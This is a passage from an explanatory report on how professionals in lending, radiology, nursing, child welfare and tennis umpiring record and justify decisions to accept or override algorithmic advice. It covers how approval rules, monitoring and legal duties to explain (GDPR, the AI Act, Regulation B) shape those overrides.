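These employees could not give their own reason for a refusal because they had not made the decision, and the system gave them little to pass on. In the bankruptcy cases, they even had an argument for lending. The employees wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. The doctors needed different information. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when scan quality might make the software's result unreliable, which would help him check the result but would be of little use to a patient.

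The recruiting director in the study had more freedom than the bankers, because his software only recommended candidates. But his team usually followed it, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. He said choosing someone else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Having to justify disagreement may discourage it. Even if it doesn't, the team will hear reasons for rejecting the AI's choice and few or none for accepting it. If the team hires a poor candidate whom the software ranked first, nobody may be able to explain afterwards why they chose that person.

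The study shows that these situations exist, but 16 interviews cannot show how common they are. Each of the AI's roles largely coincided with one sector, so the bankers' difficulties may come from banking as much as from the AI's role. The researchers did not interview customers or the managers who chose the systems, and nobody checked whether the disputed refusals were mistakes. The same sessions supplied material for a design study published in 2024, so the interviews are older than the paper. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their three roles are not a complete list.

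### Reasons supplied after the decision

Professionals who can give a reason for a decision may still be wrong about what caused it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

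People will even defend choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Some who missed it justified the choice with details that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

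These were quick choices with little at stake, and professionals have training and evidence that the participants lacked. But something similar probably happens in serious decisions. In the study of bail judges, the weaker judges released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case about a violent crime. A judge is unlikely to give that as a reason for detaining someone, or even to be aware of it, and would more naturally point to something in the defendant's own file.

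A reason found after a decision can still justify it. If the file contains a credible threat against a witness, the threat may justify detention even if the judge did not consider it. But an organisation that wants to know whether its staff check the AI needs the reason that actually led to the decision. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis and then looks for symptoms that fit may write the same note as a doctor who noticed the symptoms first.

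### Radiologists and results without reasons

A decision is especially hard to explain when it is based on an AI result that came without reasons. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months, they observed more than 500 hours of the radiologists' work and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used an AI tool that gave a result without explaining it. The radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed with AI.

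Only the lung specialists regularly reconciled the AI's results with their own. When the software marked a spot they had not considered suspicious, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared earlier scans. One radiologist examined three such marks, accepted two and rejected the other. Another rejected two marks because they were only "parts of the bones protruding from the chest", a reason he could give without knowing why the software had marked them.

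The breast specialists usually dismissed unexpected marks after a brief look. They each saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The researchers say the specialists did not really engage with the tool, but some of the quick dismissals had good reasons. One radiologist ignored a marked area because she had seen the same mass in images from a couple of years earlier, which a reviewer could not have told from the speed of her decision.

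The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. Its radiologists compared each X-ray with a book of standard images at one-year intervals, while the AI gave results such as "11 years 8 months". One radiologist said that if someone asked her how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she would have to admit that she didn't know. In another case, she judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, and the AI put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray again for what had led the AI to its figure, found nothing that persuaded her, and kept her own estimate.

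If she had found a feature that fitted the higher figure, her report might have given it as the reason, even though she had looked for it only because of the AI. She could also have accepted the AI's figure because published tests had found that the tool agreed with radiologists on whether bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. A tool's accuracy on similar X-rays is a legitimate reason to accept its result, and it may be the best reason available when the AI is more accurate than the person using it. But the professional should then record that reason instead of implying that they read the image independently.

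Two of the bone specialists wondered whether the AI was relying on the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. A map of the areas that most influenced the result could have helped. The underlying algorithm could produce such maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the lung specialists made more effort because the tool reduced their uncertainty and because their detailed scans gave them more to examine. The researchers had no long-term results for the patients, so they cannot say whether this effort led to better diagnoses. They studied a single well-funded hospital and began their fieldwork in 2019.

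### What clinicians write when they override an alert

Hospitals already collect reasons from doctors on a large scale, because many prescribing systems ask for one when a doctor overrides a drug warning. These warnings usually come from simple rules and name the problem, such as two drugs that interact, so doctors know why the warning appeared. However, they often record little about why they rejected it.

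*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* analysed about 4.2 million overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals, where users could choose a reason from a menu or type their own.

| Recorded reason | Share of overridden alerts |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| None selected | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
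| Typed by the user | less than 0.5% |

In about four-fifths of overrides, the record contained either no reason or only the fact that a physician had approved, which doesn't explain the decision. More than two-thirds of the typed entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Professionals typed an explanation in real words for only about one override in a thousand, and in some of those cases they wrote only that a doctor had ordered the drug.

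Even a specific answer may leave out the reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study, examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care. Clinicians most often answered "will monitor as recommended" (43.9% of cases). This could be a good plan, but a reviewer would have to check elsewhere in the patient's record whether anyone carried it out. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and added an explanation in only 18 of those cases. In six, they said another health worker had recommended the drug.

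Menu options also limit what doctors can say. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of 1,243 times. In 88% of the overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These answers record what the doctor intends to do next but not whether the recommendation was wrong. Apart from "other", the menu had no option for a doctor who simply disagreed. Some doctors used the comment box to say so, while others wrote that the decision belonged to another physician or that the patient could not tolerate the drug.

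A professional's failure to give a reason is weak evidence that the decision was bad. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, so most were apparently acceptable, as were most overrides in the Seoul emergency department.

Good explanations also take time. Park and colleagues report that the Seoul system produced 39,286 alerts in 11 months, or about 117 a day. If physicians spent one minute explaining their response to each, the department's physicians would together spend nearly two hours a day on explanations, many of them for irrelevant alerts. A hospital would do better to remove those alerts before asking physicians for better explanations.

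### European duties to explain

The law sometimes requires an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified how this applies to credit.

In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The rule can therefore apply to a credit agency even when an employee of the lender formally makes the final decision.

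In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the system had actually used their data to reach its result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. The bankers in the interview study wanted a similar explanation for their customers. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

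Both rulings concern the system's logic, and an account of that logic does not explain why a loan officer trusted the score. If the officer weighs the score against other evidence instead of deferring to it, the decision may no longer count as fully automated under this part of the GDPR, and the applicant may then lose the right to that account as well.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person was involved. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people seriously affected by such a decision may ask about "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and for "the main elements of the decision taken".

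The main elements of the decision could include a professional's reasons. If an officer refused the loan because the applicant's card balances had doubled, that would surely be one of them. If the officer accepted the recommendation without thinking, an honest account of the AI's role would be that the software had in effect made the decision. But the bank can say this only if it knows what the officer did, and Article 86 does not itself require it to record her reasons.

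The right is also limited in scope, covering credit scoring but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates through its rules on products such as medical devices. A patient therefore usually could not use it to ask why a radiologist agreed with AI. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc doubts that the article will have much practical effect alongside the GDPR, and Article 86 indeed applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

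It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), and Article 86 has no separate date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The right formally applies already, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply, so a lender could reasonably argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until then.

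Some systems may remain exempt after that date. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that leaves an old scoring model unchanged could still argue in 2029 that Article 86 does not apply to the model.

### Notices of refused credit in the United States

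US law more clearly distinguishes the model's reasons from the loan officer's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the stated reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If a scoring model leads to the refusal, the notice must give factors that the model scored. If the application passes the model but an officer then refuses it on their own judgement, the notice must give the factors that the officer reviewed.

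It covers only part of that reasoning, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" on a notice without adding that the applicant had lived at an address for too short a time. In the loan example, the bank would meet this duty by listing the bankruptcy and the card balances, even if it did not say whether the officer had considered the hospital bill. If the officer had overridden the model and approved the loan, the applicant would not have received a notice, and the officer's reasons might not appear anywhere.

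### A record that a reviewer could follow

To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs to know what the professional thought before seeing the AI's advice, what the AI recommended, and what determined the final decision. The table shows how an officer might record the loan decision if she had accepted the refusal for a good reason, and if she had overridden it.

| | Officer accepts the refusal | Officer overrides it and lends |
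|---|---|---|
| Own view before seeing the AI's advice | Lend, because income covers the repayments | Lend, because income covers the repayments |
| What the AI showed | 14% risk against a limit of 10%, main factors, version of the model | The same |
| Fact that settled the decision | Card balances have doubled since March, which I had missed | The bankruptcy followed a hospital bill, and she has paid on time for two years |
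| What would have changed it | Proof that she has paid off the cards | A missed payment since the bankruptcy |
| Do I agree with the outcome? | Yes | Yes |
| What the applicant heard | Recent bankruptcy and high card balances | The terms of the loan |

When the officer accepts the AI's advice, her earlier view is the most informative part of the record because it shows that the AI changed her mind. The reviewer can then confirm from the file that the card balances doubled. The radiologists in the hospital study already formed a judgement before opening the AI's result, so a hospital that works this way would only need software to save that judgement first.

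The question about agreement covers people who follow advice they think is wrong, like Melissa Beebe, the nurse with the false sepsis alert. If she could record "I followed the protocol but doubt the alert because of the patient's leukaemia", the hospital would learn that she had noticed the problem and that its rules, as she understood them, had stopped her from acting on it. She would be more likely to write this if she trusted the hospital not to use it against her.

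Organisations should record reasons for accepting advice as well as for overriding it. In the earlier example, a reviewer overrides 58 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations and catches 40 of its 100 errors. The other 60 errors are among the 942 accepted recommendations, so an organisation that asks for reasons only after an override will have no explanation for any of them. Recording detailed reasons for all 942 would take too long, but a random sample of 100 would include about six of the errors. For the rest, saving the professional's first view and final decision could be enough. Using the same form for accepting and overriding also avoids making disagreement more work than agreement.

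Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, proposes that doctors explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record, that software make disagreement easy, and that hospitals audit patterns of error. The proposal sensibly covers acceptance, but Gitau does not test it, and confirmation alone could become another automatic click. The Saudi hospitals' records contain more than 1.8 million entries recording a physician's approval.

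An organisation can test whether a record contains enough detail by hiding the final decision and asking a second professional to work out from the rest of the record what it was and which fact settled it. If they can't, the reasons are too vague. Even if they can, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, especially now that a chatbot can write a plausible justification for either choice.

An organisation could also test people's explanations by planting some false recommendations in a training exercise and comparing the reasons people give for accepting them with the reasons they give for accepting sound ones. If the two sets are equally detailed and confident, reviewers should not treat a well-written reason as evidence that someone checked the advice.

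## Justifications, sign-offs and monitoring that make disagreement costly

Organisations that require staff to justify their decisions often do so only when someone rejects the AI's advice. Some also require a supervisor's approval or count how often staff disagree. These procedures can stop careless overrides, but they also give professionals a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong.

### What a professional risks by disagreeing

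Suppose a professional believes that the AI is wrong with probability *w*. If they follow the advice and it is wrong, they face blame worth *F*. If they override the advice and it was right, they face blame worth *O*. Overriding also costs them *c* in effort and trouble, whatever the outcome. Someone guided only by these costs overrides when

*w·F* > (1 − *w*)*·O* + *c*

This means that *w* has to exceed (*O* + *c*) / (*F* + *O*). The numbers below are illustrative.

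| Blame for wrongly following (*F*) | Blame for wrongly overriding (*O*) | Cost of the procedure (*c*) | How sure the professional must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | about 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | never overrides |

With equal blame and no procedure, the professional overrides the AI whenever it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. A procedure with a burden of 2 raises that threshold to 60%. If the organisation also blames people less for following bad advice, the threshold rises to about 86%. In the last row, the burden of the procedure is greater than the blame for following bad advice, so even someone certain that the AI is wrong will comply.

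Melissa Beebe was sure that her patient's sepsis alert was wrong. Someone that sure has little reason to fear blame for a mistaken override, so under the model, her compliance would come mainly from the trouble of getting a physician's approval. The model leaves out professionals' concern for their patients and clients. That concern lowers the threshold when following bad advice would do serious harm, but may barely change it when the harm is a needless blood test.

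### Defaults, extra clicks and written reasons

The procedure that requires the least work is a form already filled in with the AI's answer. It saves time when the AI is usually right, and it helps an organisation treat similar cases alike. But a professional who agrees can leave the form unchanged, so no one can tell from the record whether they considered the case carefully.

A default can also change how people feel about outcomes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models someone who chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The person treats the recommended option as a reference point and weighs losses from that point more heavily than equal gains, so they follow the recommendation more often than their own information justifies. In the cost model, this is like a rise in *O*, even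 if no manager has threatened to blame anyone. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making recommendations less cautious and withholding information when the algorithm is least certain.

An extra click or confirmation screen prevents accidental overrides and gives the professional a moment to reconsider. The effort is small, but it can matter when someone handles many cases a day. In the annotation experiment with emissions figures, people missed more errors when correcting them took extra typing.

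In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. When the scoring tool labels a call for mandatory investigation, staff who want to close it must explain why in writing, which takes longer than accepting the label. The tool's designers intended this to slow people down and make them reflect, and also hoped to learn about faulty scores.

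The staff found the explanations tedious to write and doubted that anyone used them. One supervisor usually received no sign that anybody had read them. Others got replies but described them as dismissive or even hostile. "We are told why we're wrong," one said. Some stopped giving feedback, so the county no longer learned much about its tool, although the requirement still discouraged overrides.

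Letting professionals enter their reasons can help them disagree with a system if those reasons can change the result. According to National Nurses United, Keck Medicine of USC used to rate how much care patients needed with a system that let nurses add reasons for a higher rating. When the hospital announced a replacement that seemed less transparent to the nurses, they demanded to bargain over it.

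### Asking for permission

If overrides need a supervisor's approval, the supervisor, who may be more experienced, can reject a poor one before it does harm. The requirement can also prevent good overrides, either because the supervisor wrongly refuses or because the professional decides not to ask.

The table shows how these effects might combine in a hypothetical example. An AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and staff want to override 60% of its wrong recommendations. Careful staff also want to override 2% of the right ones, and careless staff 10%. Supervisors approve 70% of the justified requests and 20% of the unjustified ones. In the last column, the trouble of asking halves the number of requests.

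| | Errors with no approval rule | Errors with approval | Errors with approval and half as many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless staff** | 130 | 76 | 88 |
| **Careful staff** | 58 | 62 | 81 |

Requiring approval for overrides greatly improves careless staff's results, even if it discourages many of them from asking. It makes careful staff's results slightly worse if they keep asking and much worse if they stop. A hospital that introduces the rule because of a few careless overrides may therefore lose more from its careful nurses than it gains from the careless ones.

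Getting permission to override software can take considerable effort. Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who need permission from a supervisor "who is three floors away", MeriTalk reports. Such a nurse has to leave other patients or wait for a call back, while following the recommendation takes no extra time. Markey was promoting a bill on the subject, and his example does not show how often this happens. However, about a third of the affected nurses in the National Nurses United survey also said they needed permission.

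Some nurses cannot change the AI's output. In a survey of nurses reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of respondents whose facilities used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, risks and discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their clinical judgement. Where devices captured images and sounds from patients, 29% said they could not change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores. A nurse who cannot correct a pain score may still be free to treat the pain, but the record will then show treatment that doesn't match the score, and the nurse may have to explain the difference to whoever reads it next.

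Clinicians warned the Wall Street Journal that colleagues who face penalties for overriding an AI will come to rely on it more, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This seems likely, since people who stop acting on their doubts have less reason to look for problems. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, but inexperience could explain this even if they faced no penalties.

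### Monitoring at the Allegheny hotline

An organisation that tracks override rates can notice staff who ignore a tool, or a tool whose advice staff keep rejecting. At the Allegheny hotline, an internal analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the mandatory label. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that "someone's watching." The staff they interviewed did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unstated limit.

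Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement. One described calls where the allegation was minor and nobody saw a safety concern, but the family's history had produced a high score. A screener would ask whether they had to send the case for investigation, and the two would talk it through "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

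This pressure also makes the supervisor's approval a weaker safeguard. Supervisors make the final decision at the hotline, and the overrides they approve count towards the rate that the analytics team discusses. A supervisor worried about the rate may refuse a justified request for the same reason that a screener hesitates to make one.

An unspoken limit could also make similar cases turn out differently. An override that might attract no attention early in the month may seem risky after many others, even if the argument for it is just as strong. In the cost model, *c* would then rise through the month for reasons unrelated to the family. A numerical target would make the limit explicit without removing this problem.

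The pressure extended to calls that did not require an investigation. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers saw the same screener switch from closing a call to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the mandatory label. The screener may have misunderstood the rule or wanted to avoid standing out, but either way, the rule for the highest scores seems to have influenced a decision it did not cover.

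Staff can also avoid an override by changing what goes into the tool. The model uses the allegation type, which screeners select from a list. One participant was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" when that might raise the score unfairly. If a lighter entry keeps the score below 18, no override is needed. The override rate then looks better, but the records become less accurate and the analytics team never learns of the disagreement. The county told staff little about how the model worked because its managers worried about such manipulation. Staff responded by working out some of the rules themselves, for example by running the tool with and without a particular relative.

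Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, pushed in the opposite direction. They sometimes complained to a supervisor about cases that the supervisor had sent them only because of pressure to follow the label. These decisions were hard to explain because the caseworkers could not see the score. The same supervisor closed a call with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to their workload. Needless investigations therefore visibly burdened colleagues as well as families, but the monthly meetings focused on overrides.

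These accounts seem to conflict with the earlier finding that hotline staff overrode about a third of mandatory labels and often made good decisions despite a fault in the scores. But that finding covers the period up to the end of 2017, and the interviews took place when the tool had been in use for about five years. Staff believed they had become less likely to disagree with it over time. They may also have kept overriding the clearest mistakes while deferring to the tool in less clear cases.

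Thirteen interviews cannot show how many justified overrides the monitoring prevented. Kawakami and colleagues also did not interview the analytics team, which may have had no limit on overrides in mind and may have wanted to learn from them. But staff respond to the limit they believe exists. If the team had no limit, telling staff so would have been an easy way to reduce the pressure.

### When following the AI looks bad

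Monitoring can also make people reject good advice. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred images. After giving an answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, then chose whether to keep their answer or switch. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of another job at twice the pay.

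Almog told a random third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Visibility apparently led them to override the AI more often, but they were no better at choosing when to do so. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the other group's switches at random, that group's benefit from the AI's help fell to almost exactly the same level as that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

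The workers knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Almog also told half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible that the specialist had been assured of their strong track records. This made no difference, and some workers later said that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

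Their fear of looking bad may have been justified. Almog asked rehired workers to score other workers' profiles and paid them more if the people they rated highly did well in the next job. On average, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each extra point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's simplified model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should keep their own answer over an 85% accurate AI's only if they are more than 85% sure of it. If each switch to the AI's answer lowers the worker's score by 36% of what a correct answer adds, that threshold falls to about 49%.

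The workers seemed to worry most about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when the feedback would also mention their use of AI. The instructions warned this group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have influenced their choice.

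Almog found similar falls in the companion experiment, where the review took place on a video call and could not affect pay, so money does not fully explain the effect. Participants who expected the review were 55% more likely to report discomfort about the call. The effects were stronger among participants from ethnic minorities, so a procedure that makes AI use visible may affect some staff more than others.

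In the cost model, this pressure works like a negative *c*. With *F* and *O* both at 10 and *c* at −2, a person overrides the AI once they are more than 40% sure it is wrong. The freelancers expected the observer to value independent judgement, while the Allegheny staff expected their managers to value use of the tool. Hospital staff could feel both pressures, because physicians judged colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills in another experiment that Almog cites. A manager therefore cannot assume that publishing override rates will make staff follow the AI more.

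### How expected review changes umpires' errors

A review procedure can change which mistakes people make without making them less accurate overall. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies tennis umpires before and after players gained the right to challenge line calls in 2006. Hawk-Eye uses cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. Umpires make their calls without seeing its result, but after a challenge, a stadium screen shows everyone whether they were right. Like professionals who expect an audit, umpires know that someone may check their decisions, although they are not overriding an AI's advice.

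In tennis, reversing a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than reversing a wrong "in" call. If an umpire lets play continue after a ball lands out, the correction normally settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so nobody knows how it would have ended. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

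The study covers 698 men's matches, 109 of them from before players could challenge calls. Once players could challenge, umpires called the closest balls "in" more often. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that umpires had become careless because the machine would correct them.

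Review corrected about 34% of the wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line but only 22% of the wrong "out" calls, so the umpires had moved towards the mistake that review exposed more often. They seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than how likely it was.

After a call was publicly reversed during a match, they also shifted their later close calls away from that kind of mistake. The shift was larger than after challenges that upheld the original call, which suggests that being wrong in public mattered more than being challenged.

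The tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Reactions within matches support their interpretation, but those comparisons are not experimental either, because players choose when to challenge.

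A hospital that examines every override but few acceptances creates a similar imbalance. A nurse who wrongly rejects an alert will probably have to explain the mistake, while one who wrongly follows an alert may never learn of it. If nurses respond as the umpires did, they will wrongly reject fewer alerts and wrongly follow more. The total number of errors might not change, so managers would have to count the two kinds separately to notice the shift. Whether it matters depends on how harmful each kind is. Almog and colleagues calculate that the umpires' new habits made review more valuable if both errors were equally harmful, but less valuable if an uncorrected wrong "in" call was more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected wrong "out" call.

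### The managers' case

Managers have good reasons to question overrides. Most of the judges in the bail study would have done better by following the algorithm. According to research by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Almog, hiring managers often overrule an algorithm because of personal biases rather than useful information that it lacks. *Man and machine* cites a sentencing study in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice. An organisation that never examines overrides could miss such unfair treatment.

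A procedure that discourages overrides can also correct for overconfidence. Suppose that professionals who feel 65% sure that the AI is wrong are right only half the time. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, they should override only when they feel more than 65% sure. With *F* and *O* both at 10, a procedure that adds a burden of 3 to each override would produce that threshold. But it would also stop a colleague whose confidence is accurate from overriding when they are 60% sure, even though they would probably be right. To set the right burden, a manager would need to know how accurate each person's confidence is, and few organisations have that information.

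Allegheny's managers also wanted the tool to correct screeners' focus on the immediate allegation. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director said that screeners wanted to concentrate on the allegation instead of the child's risk a year or two later, which the tool estimates. One screener told the researchers that the tool should have no role, and another said that the score never changed their recommendation. If the score never changed anyone's recommendation, the county would gain nothing from it, so managers could reasonably ask why a screener had dismissed it.

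But some staff had a serious objection to the score, because they thought their job was to decide whether a child was in immediate danger. One pointed out that the county's involvement increases the chance of removal, since only the county can remove a child. Monitoring cannot make managers and staff agree on what the decision is for, and until they do, a high override rate may reflect different aims rather than poor judgement.

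Overrides also provide information about the AI. Allegheny County might have found the fault in its scores sooner if its staff's disagreements had reached someone who took them seriously. Managers therefore need records of overrides, and those records will be better if staff do not expect to get into trouble for overriding.

### Procedures that cost less

In the cost model, a procedure discourages overriding the AI only if it is more burdensome than the procedure for following it. If both require the same form, *c* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The recruiting director who felt a need to defend rejecting the software's candidate would then also have to defend accepting that candidate.

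Asking for reasons for only a random sample of decisions keeps the work manageable. Suppose a team handles 1,000 recommendations a month and overrides 58 of them, and each written reason takes five minutes.

| | Reasons for every override | Reasons for a random 10% of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time per override | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Expected time per acceptance | none | 30 seconds |
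| Overrides explained in a year | 696 | about 70 |
| Acceptances explained in a year | none | about 1,130 |
| Total time in a year | 58 hours | 100 hours |

The sample takes more time overall and yields explanations for fewer overrides, but disagreeing is no more work than agreeing. The software should prompt for the reason immediately after the professional commits to a decision. If the prompt came before the decision, some people might switch to whichever answer was easier to explain, and if it came a week later, they might have forgotten their real reason. An organisation that needs to examine more overrides can have reviewers read the files, which adds no work for the person who disagreed.

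Even a procedure that requires the same work to accept or reject an AI's output can be a burden if the AI is often wrong. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. He told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. The rule is neutral about whether to follow the alert, but it uses time that nurses need for other judgements. The Dutch data protection authority warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of human review, according to PrivacyWeb's *consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*.

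Requiring approval for an override is easiest to justify when the override could do serious, irreversible harm and there is time to ask. When waiting is dangerous, or the override is easy to reverse, the professional could act first and a supervisor could review the decision later. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert might delay the blood test, record a time to check the patient again and notify a physician. This involves the physician without making the nurse wait for an answer, though it would be unsafe if nobody read the messages.

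Organisations can also design alerts that call for judgement instead of a particular action. Columbia University researchers developed a system called Concern, which treats frequent checks by nurses and notes such as "seems off" as signs that a patient may be deteriorating. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it prompts nurses at Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston to assess the patient. A nurse who does so and finds nothing wrong has not overridden the alert.

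Override rates are a poor measure of quality, so managers would do better to examine outcomes. UC Davis Health, where Beebe works, tested a wearable sensor called BioButton alongside its existing monitors for about a year. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital decided not to adopt it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage.

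Reviewers have to examine the outcomes of acceptances as carefully as those of overrides, or they will create the same imbalance the umpires faced. Reviewing acceptances also raises *F*, because people who wrongly follow the AI can expect someone to notice. In the illustrative model, raising *F* from 4 to 10 lowers the threshold from about 86% to 60% without any change to the override procedure. But if managers use the reviews mainly to assign blame, staff may choose whichever decision is easier to defend. Outcomes are also noisy, so reviewers should pool many cases before judging anyone and ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the professional knew at the time.

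Kawakami and colleagues recommend designing measures of decision quality with staff, giving staff feedback on the strengths as well as the shortcomings of their decisions, and discussing the tool's mistakes openly. They did not test these proposals, but the hotline staff's complaints suggest that replying usefully to the reasons staff write down would be a good start.

An organisation can check whether its procedure suppresses good overrides. In Allegheny County, families who score 17, just below the mandatory label, should be fairly similar to those who score 18. If investigations rise much more between 17 and 18 than between 16 and 17, the label is probably changing decisions. The county could then compare what investigators find at 17 and 18. If the extra visits at 18 rarely uncover a child who needs help, the label is mostly preventing justified overrides. If they often do, it is preventing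 staff from making mistakes.

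## Targets and discipline for departing from an algorithm

An employer can discourage overrides by judging staff on how closely their results match an algorithm's predictions, even without requiring a form or a sign-off. The best-documented example is naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that manages older Americans' care after they leave hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in four 2023 articles, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

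### What nH Predict estimates

NaviHealth works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. After an operation or a serious illness, many members need weeks of care in a nursing home. The insurer pays for this care only while the member meets Medicare's criteria, such as needing skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day.

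NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates the length of the stay and a discharge date by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's illnesses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the software estimated 17 days.

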